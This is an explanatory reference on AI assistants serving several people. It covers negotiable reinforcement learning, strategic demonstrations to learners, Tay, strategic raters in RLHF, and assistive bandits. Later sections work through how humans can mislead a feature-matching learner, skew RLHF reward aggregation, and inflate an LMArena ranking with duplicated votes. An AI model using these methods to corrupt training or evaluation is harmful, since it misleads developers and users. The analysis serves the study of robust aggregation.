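Ada and Ben have so far disagreed only about what they want, but people who share an assistant may also disagree about the facts, such as whether a supplier is reliable or whether it will rain. Negotiable reinforcement learning models this case. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves its main theorem. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a revised version, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) adds a small experiment.

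The assistant in this model knows what both people want, so neither person has a private θ. The earlier games gave all players one shared prior, but here each person has a separate one. The two people agree on the assistant's complete policy before it starts, and the assistant is committed to that policy. Only the assistant acts from then on, so the solution concept is Pareto optimality and not an equilibrium.

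### Two models of one world

Each person describes the assistant's task as a POMDP. The two POMDPs must have the same actions, observations and number of steps, so that any policy for one is also a policy for the other. They may differ in everything else, including the hidden states, the probabilities and the utility function.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would raise one person's expected utility without lowering the other's, when each person calculates with their own beliefs. (Critch's first paper and the 2018 paper use a weaker test, which a policy fails only if another is better for both people. The two tests differ only for a planner that gives someone no weight at all and may therefore harm that person for no reason.)

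The two people must also know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. Robert Aumann proved that people with a common prior can't continue to disagree once they have common knowledge of each other's opinions. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch said that people don't start from a common prior, because their genes, cultures and educations differ. He added that they rarely have common knowledge of a disagreement, since a longer conversation usually uncovers a misunderstanding or a difference in information. This second point is also a problem for his own model, which assumes such common knowledge.

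### The shifting-weights theorem

Critch's theorem says that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, which are not negative and sum to 1, such that after every history h the assistant chooses the action a that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | h, a].

P₁(o) is the probability that the first person's model assigned to the assistant's observations so far, given the assistant's actions. E₁[U₁ | h, a] is that person's expected utility, under their own beliefs, if the assistant takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The second person's terms are defined the same way.

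The assistant therefore judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and it gives more weight to whoever predicted its observations better. If the two people have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal and the weights never change. The assistant then maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities, as in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

### A bet on rain

Suppose everyone knows that Ada's θ is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.2, so she strongly prefers paperclips and he strongly prefers staples. Tomorrow the assistant will look out of the window and then fill the shared cupboard. Ada gives rain a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.2. The weather makes no difference to what either of them wants in the cupboard. Both start with a weight of 0.5. (The calculations are this reference's own.)

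| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's weight before rescaling | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Ben's weight before rescaling | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Rescaled weights, Ada and Ben | 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.11 and 0.89 |
| Assistant makes | 90 paperclips | 90 staples |
| Value to Ada and Ben | 81 and 18 | 9 and 72 |

Ada expects 0.9 × 81 + 0.1 × 9 = 73.8 from this policy, and Ben expects 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 72 = 61.2. If the weights stayed at 0.5, the assistant would make 50 of each in any weather, which is worth 50 to each person. Beforehand, both prefer the shifting weights because each expects to win the bet. Each expects their own weight to rise from 0.5 to about 0.75.

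Other fixed weights help one person and hurt the other. If Ada's fixed weight is above 0.51, for example, the assistant always makes paperclips, so she gets 81 and Ben gets 18. No fixed weights give both Ada at least 73.8 and Ben at least 61.2.

Critch and Russell prove the same thing for two people about to share a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it, and half a cake is worth 20. Neither person cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If they agree to let the colour decide who gets the whole cake, with Alice getting a red one and Bob a green one, each expects 27, compared with 20 from splitting it.

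### Back to a single planning problem

The proof turns the two people's POMDPs into one.

1. The assistant may toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies. Each person's expected utility is then the average of what they expect from the two, so the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal policy lies on the edge of this set and therefore maximises w₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · E₂[U₂] for some weights.
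2. Now imagine a world that begins with a hidden coin toss, B. With probability w₁ the world follows the first person's model and pays out the first person's utility. Otherwise it follows the second person's model and pays out the second person's utility. The expected payoff of any policy in this world is exactly the weighted sum from step 1.
3. This world, called a mixture POMDP, is an ordinary problem for one decision-maker. After each observation the assistant updates its belief about B with Bayes' theorem, so the probability of each side of the coin is proportional to that person's starting weight times P₁(o) or P₂(o).
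4. The best action maximises the expected payoff under this belief, which gives the formula in the theorem.

The mixture has only as many states as the two original problems combined. As with the coordinator in the one-human game, a problem with several people becomes a problem with one planner. This reduction works even though the humans disagree, because they have no actions left to take and so cannot refuse an instruction.

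The coin is a fiction, since neither Ada nor Ben thinks rain would show that Ada's wishes are the right ones. Critch concedes that using the mixture means confusing facts with values. He suggests that a person who weighed several outlooks like this might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

The forum essay *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* describes this update as a bet. Ada bets all her weight, 0.45 on rain and 0.05 on no rain. Ben bets all of his, 0.10 on rain and 0.40 on no rain. If it rains, they divide the whole pot in proportion to their bets on rain, so Ada gets 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The payoffs are the same as under the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much money to bet.

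The usual argument for Kelly betting is that the gambler's utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, but the essay points out that utility rarely grows this way with weight in a coalition. Most small changes in weight have no effect, and a few change the decision. Ada needs a weight of only 0.51 after rain to get her paperclips, so the rest of her 0.82 gains her nothing. The bets are part of a policy that is Pareto optimal for the pair, but a selfish person might choose different bets.

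### The frozen-lake experiment

Desai and colleagues tested the theorem in FrozenLake, a standard simulated grid that an agent crosses to reach a goal. The first person wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The researchers solved the mixture POMDP approximately, using 331 sample beliefs about which person's model is right.

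In the first run, the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, but by the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned towards goal 1. Eight successes have a probability of 1 under the first person's model and 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, under the second person's, so the ratio of the second person's weight to the first's had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value.

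On slippery ice, the agent's first move failed. The first person's model had given this failure a probability of zero, so that person's weight immediately dropped to zero and could never recover. The agent went to goal 2.

Desai and colleagues also examined when the losing person would notice that they were losing. From each position along the way, they ran 100 simulations in the world as that person believed it to be and recorded the average reward. On the firm ice, the second person's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned at frame 9, and then fell sharply. On the slippery ice, the first person remained optimistic until the first slip.

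The experiment illustrates the mechanism but is not a demanding test. Reviewers for NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, noted that the experiment used only one small environment and that the agent could see its position, although the theory is about partial observation. One reviewer also objected to the name "reinforcement learning", because the agent plans with models it already has and doesn't learn from rewards.

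### When the loser wants to renegotiate

Once it has rained, Ben knows he will get 18 and would like to reopen the agreement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts work only if both people remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. They leave to future work the case in which people keep some control over the assistant.

The assistant itself has no reason to break the agreement if its objective is the payoff in the mixture POMDP, because an optimal policy for a POMDP remains optimal at every later step. An assistant that maximised the plain sum would again have reason to make 50 of each instead of the promised paperclips. The designers must therefore build the shifting weights into the assistant's objective, and the two people must be unable to change that objective later.

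### Weights that drift towards one person

A single bet may be harmless, but the assistant settles a new one with every observation. Suppose it fills the cupboard every day and Ada is right that it rains on 90% of days. After ten days, nine of them rainy, Ben's weight is about 1 in 95,000. The assistant then ignores him even when he cares about something far more than Ada does.

The weight shifts toward whoever predicts better, even if both predict badly. If it rained on five of the ten days, both people's estimates would be poor, but Ada's weight would fall to about 0.05 because her estimate of 0.9 was worse. The weights drift this far because neither person revises their estimate. If both had given the true rate of rain some probability and learned from each day's weather, their predictions would converge and the weights would settle, though possibly far from where they started.

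Critch told Filan that he regards the theorem as partly a negative result and not as advice. When Filan asked how the work could make the world worse, Critch said that large harm was unlikely, but that it would perhaps be most likely to happen if someone applied the formula to people who had agreed to it without realising they would lose. He sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. A policy that looks good to everybody beforehand makes people more willing to share a powerful system instead of building rival ones, but it penalises those who were misinformed. He would like people to share information first, so that they start with more equal knowledge, and he would like to add some fairness requirement, though he had no formula for one.

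Filan compared the arrangement to the stock market, which rewards good predictors and has lasted. Critch replied that the market concentrates resources in institutions that can afford the best predictions, and that movements such as Occupy Wall Street have protested against this. A conference reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

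### Choosing the starting weights

The theorem gives no way to choose w₁ and w₂. A policy that serves only Ada is also Pareto optimal. Critch therefore lists as an open problem how to ensure that each person gets at least what they could get without an agreement.

Adjusting the weights may not be enough to get both people to accept a policy. In the rain example, any starting weight for Ada between about 0.19 and 0.81 leads to the same policy, so bargaining over weights in that range would change nothing. If Ben could get 65 on his own, he would refuse the 61.2 he expects from that policy. To keep him, the assistant could choose at random at the start, with probability 0.6, to replace the 90 paperclips after rain with 50 of each. Ben would then expect about 65 and Ada about 57. At a starting weight of about 0.19 for Ada, the assistant is indifferent between the two responses to rain, so the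 theorem allows this policy but doesn't single it out.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Ada and Ben both accept the bet only because at least one of them is mistaken. The bet benefits Ada if the true chance of rain is above 0.57 and Ben if it is below 0.41, so it cannot benefit both. Their payoffs sum to 99 after rain and 81 otherwise, always less than the 100 they would have had from 50 of each.

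Economists call this spurious unanimity. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates it with two camps of voters who disagree about an amendment. Each camp believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side, so both support a rule that requires a two-thirds majority. The paper concludes that when beliefs differ, unanimous preference for an option is not a compelling reason to choose it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that the problem can arise even when people have the same set of possible beliefs, and proposes respecting unanimity only where people's tastes agree.

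A planner could refuse to settle such bets. The rule in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) averages people's beliefs, rescales their utilities to the same range, and adds the utilities up. Of the three possible outputs, it selects 50 of each whatever the weather. In *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), a decision-maker consults experts with different priors. She may reject even their unanimous valuation, because their disagreement about the facts makes her doubt their competence.

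But nobody may want to use a planner that overrules unanimous preferences, which is Critch's practical argument for Pareto optimality. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recalls formal results by Hylland and Zeckhauser and by Mongin, which show that a group acting on a single set of probabilities and a single utility function can respect every unanimous preference among people with different beliefs only if one person dictates. The paper extends the impossibility to more flexible kinds of group preference. The original results don't apply to the mixture planner because it uses Ada's probability of rain for Ada's utility and Ben's for Ben's, rather than a single probability for both.

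### Misreported beliefs

The theorem takes people's beliefs as given, but in practice the assistant would have to ask people what they believe. The rain example shows that the shifting weights don't remove the problem of people cheating by misreporting their beliefs. One NIPS reviewer thought they did, since the assistant gives more weight to people who provide a model that predicts well.

Suppose Ada reports a probability of 0.5 for rain instead of 0.9, and Ben reports honestly. If it rains, her weight is 0.71, which is still enough for the assistant to make 90 paperclips. If it stays dry, her weight is 0.38 instead of 0.11, and the assistant makes 50 of each instead of 90 staples. Her expected payoff under her true beliefs rises from 73.8 to 0.9 × 81 + 0.1 × 50 = 77.9. Ben's falls from 61.2 to 43.6, which is less than he would get with fixed equal weights. The false report helps Ada because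 it lowers her weight on rainy days, when she had more than she needed, and raises it on dry days, when the extra weight changes what the assistant makes.

Critch listed honest reporting as an unsolved problem, along with how the assistant should learn people's beliefs and utilities. Economists have since studied related questions. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) considers a society that combines its members' reported beliefs into one and invests accordingly, even though members may misreport. In 2020, Bahel and Sprumont characterised the rules that respect unanimity and never reward anyone for misreporting values or beliefs. *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* (2026) builds on their result and works with rules that assign possible states of the world to different people.

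A simple rule of this kind would let Ada choose what goes into the cupboard when it rains and let Ben choose when it doesn't. She would choose paperclips and he would choose staples, so they would get the same result as with honest reports and shifting weights, without having to state a probability. If the rule instead gave Ada the dry days and Ben the wet ones, both would want to swap. As long as a swap needs both people's consent, neither can gain by lying about whether they want one.

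## Learning from the demonstrations of several people

In apprenticeship learning, an assistant watches a person do a task, infers a reward that would explain the behaviour, and uses that reward to do the task itself. In July 2020, Fickinger and colleagues extended this to several people and called it multi-principal apprenticeship learning. Each human communicates only through demonstrations, and the assistant then acts alone.

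### The model

The world is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has finitely many states and actions and runs for a fixed number of steps T, the horizon. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over those steps. For example, colleagues might each steer a cleaning robot around the office once by remote control, and the robot then plans its own route.

1. Each human i, who alone knows their reward Rᵢ, gives the assistant a trajectory τᵢ. (The July paper allows several trajectories per person.)
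2. The assistant applies a learning rule g to all the trajectories.
3. The assistant follows the resulting policy, which produces its own trajectory.

The assistant aims to maximise the sum of the humans' rewards from its own trajectory, while each human cares only about their own reward from it. In this version, demonstrating gives no reward in itself, so a human cares about τᵢ only because of its effect on the assistant. Both 2020 papers also study demonstrations that reward the demonstrator directly, which a later section covers. The assistant has committed to g, and the solution concept is dominant strategies, so the model needs no prior over rewards.

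There are two ways to build g. The assistant can infer each person's reward separately, add the rewards up and plan for the total, or it can pool all the trajectories and infer a single reward, as if one person had given every demonstration. Pooling is reasonable when people largely agree. Fickinger and colleagues cite a result by Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia that one family of pooling methods finds a good policy if everyone's reward is a random variation on the same underlying reward, but the demonstrators in their own setting may want completely different things.

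### Adding up inferred rewards

An assistant that adds up the rewards it infers from several people needs those rewards on a common scale. As the background section explained, people's choices don't supply one, even if everyone demonstrates honestly. Fickinger and colleagues compare this problem to ordinal voting, in which people rank the options without saying how strongly they feel, and note that the collective decision may therefore not be the best one for the group.

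If the assistant applies the noisy-choice rule with the same β to everyone, people who choose more consistently seem to care more. Suppose Ada steers the robot along her preferred route 95% of the time and Ben along his 73% of the time. If the assistant assumes β = 1 for both, it infers that the better route is worth about 3 more to Ada and about 1 more to Ben, so Ada's preference counts three times as much in the sum. But Ben may care as much as Ada and be worse at steering. The rule also gives people a reason to choose more consistently than they naturally would.

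Some normalisation has to fill the gap. In their bandit model, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's rewards add up to 1. Another common choice is to give everyone's worst option 0 and their best option 1. The choice can change the decision, as in this example of an assistant ordering lunch for two. (Calculations in this section that name no source are again this reference's own.)

| | Curry | Pasta | Pizza |
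|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, scaled from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ben, scaled from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 1 | **1.1** | 0.8 |
| Ada, scaled to add up to 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Ben, scaled to add up to 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Sum | **0.91** | 0.65 | 0.44 |

Making everyone's rewards add up to 1 favours people like Ada, who have one strong favourite, over people like Ben, who enjoy several things.

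An assistant that pools the trajectories still weighs people against each other, even though it never estimates their individual rewards. It counts every trajectory equally, however strongly the person feels, so someone who supplies nine of the ten trajectories has 90% of the weight.

### Trajectories as votes

If the world has only one state and lasts one step, a trajectory is a single action and the model is an election. Each person names an action, and the rule picks one. Longer trajectories only add more candidates. On a grid with four possible moves, for instance, there are 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, sequences of 40 moves, which is still a finite number. As in an election, people can show something other than their true favourite without penalty.

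This allows Fickinger and colleagues to apply a theorem from Gibbard's (1978) *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*. A game form is a game without payoffs. It has finitely many players, strategies and outcomes, and it assigns a lottery over the outcomes to every combination of strategies. The learning rule g is a game form in which trajectories serve as both strategies and outcomes. A game form is straightforward if every player has a dominant strategy for every possible set of utilities. Gibbard proved that any straightforward game form is a probability mixture of game forms that are each either unilateral, meaning only one player can influence the outcome, or duple, meaning only two outcomes are possible.

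A straightforward learning rule must therefore work like a lottery held before anyone demonstrates. The lottery picks either one person, who then chooses from a fixed menu, or two outcomes, one of which the assistant must then produce. Such rules can be straightforward because someone who chooses alone has no reason to choose strategically, and in a majority vote between two outcomes, nobody gains by supporting the one they like less.

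Such rules can leave everyone worse off than necessary. Suppose the assistant in the office-supplies game tosses a coin and makes whatever the winner wants. Ada, with θ = 0.9, would choose 90 paperclips, and Ben, with θ = 0.2, would choose 90 staples. Ada gets 81 if she wins and 9 if she loses, and Ben gets 72 or 18, so each expects 45. Both would prefer 50 of each item, which is worth 50 to each of them for certain, but neither can get it by demonstrating. A rule with only two possible outputs could include 50 of each, but its designers would have to choose the two outputs before they knew what anyone wanted.

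Two earlier theorems cover narrower cases. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) proves that a rule without chance can guarantee every player a dominant strategy only if it is trivial. Fickinger and colleagues conclude that, with a deterministic assistant, either one human dictates the result or only two trajectories are possible. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) allows lotteries but assumes that people submit rankings. It shows that any such scheme that is strategy-proof and always produces Pareto-optimal outcomes must be a mixture of dictatorships.

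The 2020 papers state the 1978 theorem for "versatile" trajectories. A trajectory is versatile if the set of utilities for which it is dominant has interior points. This means that it is the best demonstration for some possible person whatever the others do, and that it stays the best if that person's utilities change slightly in any direction. A trajectory that was dominant only for someone exactly indifferent between two rooms would not be versatile, since the slightest preference for either room would end its dominance.

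Gibbard's theorem allows players to have any utilities over the outcomes, but when the outcomes are trajectories in a Markov decision process, the possible utilities are restricted. The value of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards for its steps, so two trajectories with the same steps in a different order are worth the same to everyone. Fickinger and colleagues don't discuss this restriction. It disappears in a one-step task, where each action can have any reward, so it doesn't exempt a learning rule meant for every task from the theorem.

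Economists avoid Gibbard's conclusion by assuming limits on people's preferences or by using payments. A standard assumption is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one ideal point on a line and likes outcomes less the further they are from it. Fickinger and colleagues reject this assumption because rewards for real tasks can have several peaks. Someone might like the robot to be in the kitchen or the study, but not in the corridor between them. They also exclude payments. People might still be unable to work out how to mislead the assistant, so Fickinger and colleagues tested this on a widely used family of learning methods.

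### How to mislead an assistant that matches features

Feature-matching methods describe a trajectory τ by a list of numbers φ(τ), such as the time spent in each room. The reward is linear, ω · φ(τ), where ω gives the weight of each feature. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning applies the noisy-choice rule to whole trajectories, so the probability of τ is exp(ω · φ(τ)) / Z(ω), where Z(ω) is the sum of exp(ω · φ) over all possible trajectories. The assistant pools N demonstrations and chooses the ω that makes them most likely. The logarithm of their joint probability is

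ω · Σ φ(τᵢ) − N · log Z(ω).

This is highest where its slope is zero. The slope of log Z(ω) is the average of φ under the fitted model, so the best ω satisfies

average of φ under the fitted model = (1/N) · Σ φ(τᵢ).

The assistant thus ends up with the average features of the demonstrations. Let fᵢ be the features that human i would like it to have. If everyone else's demonstrations are fixed, human i can set the right-hand side equal to fᵢ and solve for their own demonstration:

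φ(τᵢ) = N · fᵢ − Σ φ(τⱼ), with the sum over everyone else.

The human multiplies their own target by the number of people and subtracts what the others show. In practice, they exaggerate, acting as though they like or dislike something more than they do.

Suppose the only feature is the share of its time, from 0 to 1, that a robot spends at the front desk. Ada's target is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.2, and each wants the actual share to be as close to their target as possible.

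| Ada shows | Ben shows | Robot's share | Ada's distance from target | Ben's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If both are honest, the robot spends 0.4 of its time at the desk. Ada can get what she wants by showing 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. Ben would then like to show 2 × 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.6, but the lowest he can show is 0, which brings the result to 0.5. Ada would now like to show 1.2 but can't go above 1, so neither has a reason to change, and this is the only equilibrium.

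Because Ada had more room to exaggerate, the result is closer to her target than if both had been honest, and further from Ben's. If each person's loss is the squared distance between the result and their target, the honest result minimizes the total loss, and exaggeration raises it from 0.08 to 0.10. The robot learns very little about either person, because any two people with targets on opposite sides of 0.5 would give it the same demonstrations, 1 and 0.

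The averaging causes the trouble here, not Gibbard's theorem, since Ada's and Ben's preferences are single-peaked. If the robot instead took the median of Ada's number, Ben's number and 0.5, honest demonstrations would still lead to 0.5, and neither person could gain by exaggerating. This works only because there is a single feature and each person has a single peak.

One person has less influence in a larger group. If nine others all showed 0.2, Ada would need to show 10 × 0.6 − 9 × 0.2 = 4.2 to reach her target of 0.6. Showing 1 instead of 0.6 would move the robot only from 0.24 to 0.28. She could move it much further if she could submit extra demonstrations.

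### Finding the misleading trajectory quickly

In a real task, Ada has to find a trajectory with the right features rather than submit a number. There are 10²⁴ sequences of moves, too many to check one by one, so Fickinger and colleagues search over occupancies. The occupancy ρ(s, a, t) is the probability that the demonstrator is in state s at step t and takes action a. A grid with 30 squares, four moves and 40 steps has only 30 × 4 × 40 = 4,800 occupancies.

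1. The human plans for their own reward and calculates the features fᵢ of the resulting policy.
2. They calculate the features to aim for, N · fᵢ − Σ φ(τⱼ).
3. They look for the occupancies whose features have the smallest squared distance from that aim. The occupancies must match the starting distribution, and the probability of being in each square must equal the probability of having moved there from the step before.
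4. They turn the occupancies into behaviour. In state s at step t, they take action a with probability ρ(s, a, t) divided by the total for all actions in that state at that step.

Step 3 is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The calculation is therefore not hard enough to protect the assistant.

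The solver's best response is approximate for two reasons. First, the occupancies may describe a randomised policy that reaches the target features only on average, so a single trajectory drawn from it can miss them. Second, matching features is a proxy for the human's goal, a high reward from the assistant's behaviour. The assistant in the July paper maximises the inferred reward instead of reproducing the fitted model's noisy behaviour, so its features may differ from the average. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge that the result of the inference is hard to optimise directly and call average features an effective proxy. An approximate solver is enough to show that people can profit from misleading the assistant, but it may underestimate how much they can gain.

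### The gridworld experiment

The July experiment uses a 5 × 6 grid with three features and a horizon of 40 steps. Two simulated humans each give one trajectory, and the robot pools them. The second human's reward weights are always (0.9, 1, 0), so this person likes the first two features and is indifferent to the third. The researchers calculated the second human's best response to two different partners.

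| Partner's weights | What the partner wants | Second human's best response |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | the first feature, which the second human also likes | the honest trajectory |
| (0, 0, 1) | the third feature, which is worth nothing to the second human | a different, misleading trajectory |

The second human's best demonstration differs between the two cases even though their reward is the same. If the method were straightforward, a single demonstration would be best against every partner. This one counterexample proves that it isn't, but a test with one reward and two partners doesn't show how often people would have a reason to mislead.

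The July solver also gives the demonstrator some credit for reward collected during the demonstration, which may help explain why honesty was best against the like-minded partner. In December, Fickinger and colleagues removed this credit and again tested the solver in a gridworld, where it found the best response very quickly. The resulting trajectory again depended on the other human's demonstration and differed from what the demonstrator would have chosen alone.

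### Microsoft's Tay

Fickinger and colleagues use the chatbot Tay to illustrate the problem. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from its conversations on Twitter and released it there in March 2016. Within a day, pranksters had trained it to post racist comments, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft's head of research apologised two days after the release (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

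The December paper identifies three conceptual problems with Tay:

- The people who trained it knew that it was learning and could use this for their own ends.
- Its creators wanted it to imitate a normal person, while its users mostly wanted entertainment.
- Some users wanted offensive entertainment and others did not. The pranksters got their way by sending extremely racist messages, and by sending a great many of them.

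The paper mainly deals with extreme inputs and with people who know that the system is learning. The pranksters sent extreme messages, much as Ada shows 1.0 when she wants 0.6. The number of messages matters in any method that gives each input equal weight.

In other respects, Tay fits the model only loosely. It had no social welfare function to maximise, and its task was to imitate people, not to infer what they wanted. Many of the offensive tweets came from users who told it to repeat after them, which required no inference. Microsoft described a coordinated attack, whereas people in the model each act alone. The pranksters probably also enjoyed sending the messages, so they benefited from the demonstrations themselves. If they wanted a thoroughly offensive chatbot, they may not have been exaggerating. Tay is good evidence that some people will exploit a system that learns from them, but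 little evidence about the particular calculation in the feature-matching attack.

### Raters who train language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models on people's preferences. As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it, human annotators rank a model's possible outputs. Developers use the rankings to build a reward model, which scores outputs, and then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. An annotator who cares how the finished model behaves has the same reason to mislead as someone demonstrating to a robot, because the ranking matters to them only through its effect on the model.

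Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who may answer strategically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of k raters has a linear reward with private weights θᵢ and compares fixed pairs of outputs, answering according to the noisy-choice rule. A strategic rater answers as though they had different weights. A training method is strategyproof if answering from one's true weights is a dominant strategy.

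They prove that two existing methods for raters with diverse preferences are not strategyproof. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, aims for the highest sum of the raters' payoffs. Their example has two features, which we can call brevity and humour. Ada cares only about brevity, with weights (1, 0), and Ben cares only about humour, with weights (0, 1). A balanced response has features (1/2, 1/2), and a terse one has (3/4, 0).

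| | Balanced response | Terse response |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's true payoff | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Ben's payoff | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sum if both are honest | **1** | 3/4 |
| Ada's payoff if she reports (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Ben's payoff | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sum with Ada's false report | 1/2 | **3/4** |

By pretending to dislike humour, Ada raises her payoff from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers Ben's from 1/2 to 0. Requiring everyone to report weights of the same length would not stop her. She could report (0.71, −0.71), which has the same length as her true weights, and the terse response would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

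MaxMin-RLHF, the other method, maximises the payoff of whoever does worst, but Ada can manipulate it with the same report. Suppose Ben now cares equally about both features, with weights (1/2, 1/2), so the balanced response is worth 1/2 to him and the terse one 3/8. With honest reports, the balanced response has a minimum payoff of 1/2 and wins. If Ada again reports (1, −1), the balanced response's minimum falls to 0 and the terse response wins with a minimum of 3/8.

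A single strategic rater can do much greater damage, as Kleine Buening and colleagues prove for Pessimistic Social Welfare. In a version of their construction with numbers added, ten raters each get almost 1 from a good response and nothing from a bad one. An eleventh gets nothing from the good response and only 0.01 from the bad one. The bad response also contains a lot of a third feature that nobody values. If the eleventh rater claims to value this feature at 10, the bad response wins by 9.9995 to 9.9990. The raters' true total value then falls from about 10 to 0.01, while the eleventh rater gains only 0.01.

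This example depends on the scale problem, because the eleventh rater can claim to care as much as the other ten put together, and the method includes no check on this. If everyone's weights had to have length 1, the bad response would lose by about 10 to 1. The example also assumes unlimited data and a response with exactly the wrong features, so it shows how bad the worst case is but not that it is likely.

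Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's results to show how much welfare a strategyproof training method can lose. They turn any election into a training problem by giving each possible output a separate feature, which lets raters rank the outputs in any order. Every strategyproof training method therefore corresponds to a strategyproof voting rule, which Gibbard showed must be a mixture of dictatorships and choices between two fixed outputs. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite but all of them like the same compromise almost as much. The compromise has a total value of almost 10, while a dictatorship picks one rater's favourite, which has a total value of about 1. Without further assumptions, no strategyproof method for k raters can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data it has.

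*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also treats alignment as a problem of this kind, in which one participant's misreport harms the others. It requires a method to be both strategyproof and unanimous. A method is unanimous if it chooses what everyone likes best whenever they all have the same preferences. Unanimity excludes rules with only two possible outcomes if everyone might prefer a third. The rules the paper studies include random dictatorships, in which a lottery picks the person who decides.

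Ordinary RLHF, which pools all the ratings into one reward model, also gives raters a reason to mislead. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, cited by Kleine Buening and colleagues, found that ordinary RLHF implicitly follows a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it, added up over all voters. A voter can therefore help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if they think the rival is second best.

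People can also influence the outcome without answering falsely, by choosing which questions to ask. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines this for LMArena, a public ranking of language models based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Someone who wants a model to rise can ask questions only in the language where it does best compared with its rivals. To simulate this, the researchers added up to 10,000 copies of existing votes in that language, about 10% of the dataset. This attack concerns evaluation, but the votes can also distort later tests that reuse the same questions. Kleine Buening and colleagues rule out this kind of influence by fixing in advance which pairs each rater compares.

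Their theorems show what a rater could gain by misleading, but they don't measure how often real raters do so. A paid rater may not know how the others answer or care much about the finished model. Strategic answers would also be hard to recognise. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that a preference comparison typically has no true label, because raters can legitimately disagree, and that the finished model's performance reveals little about any one rater's work.

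Honest raters can produce misleading data too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot from the context. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's judgement about harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. A strategic rater hides a stable preference, but if many other raters have none, developers may be unable to tell from the answers alone whether a rater is lying, has unusual tastes or is guessing.

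## What choices between arms reveal about several people's rewards

A bandit is a repeated choice among M options, called arms. In each round somebody pulls an arm, which produces a reward. Pulling an arm never changes the arms, so there is no state to track, and the bandit isolates what an assistant can learn from choices alone. If the assistant serves one person who knows what they like, it only has to find that person's favourite arm. Finding each person's favourite may not be enough when there are several people, because the best arm for the group can be nobody's favourite.

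### Assisting one person

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study an assistant that helps one human. Each arm pays random rewards with a fixed average, and each round has three steps:

1. The human suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and the rewards they paid.
2. The assistant pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the assistant pulled and what it paid. The assistant doesn't see the reward.

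The pair want to keep their regret low. Regret here is the total shortfall compared with pulling the best arm in every round.

The problem is easy when the human already knows the arms and suggests the best one more often than any other, with independent errors. The assistant can then pull whichever arm she has suggested most often. If she suggests the best arm with probability f* and arm i with probability fᵢ, the probability that she has suggested arm i at least as often as the best arm after t suggestions is at most exp(−t(√f* − √fᵢ)²). This bound shrinks by a constant factor every round, so its sum over infinitely many rounds is finite, and the expected regret is finite too.

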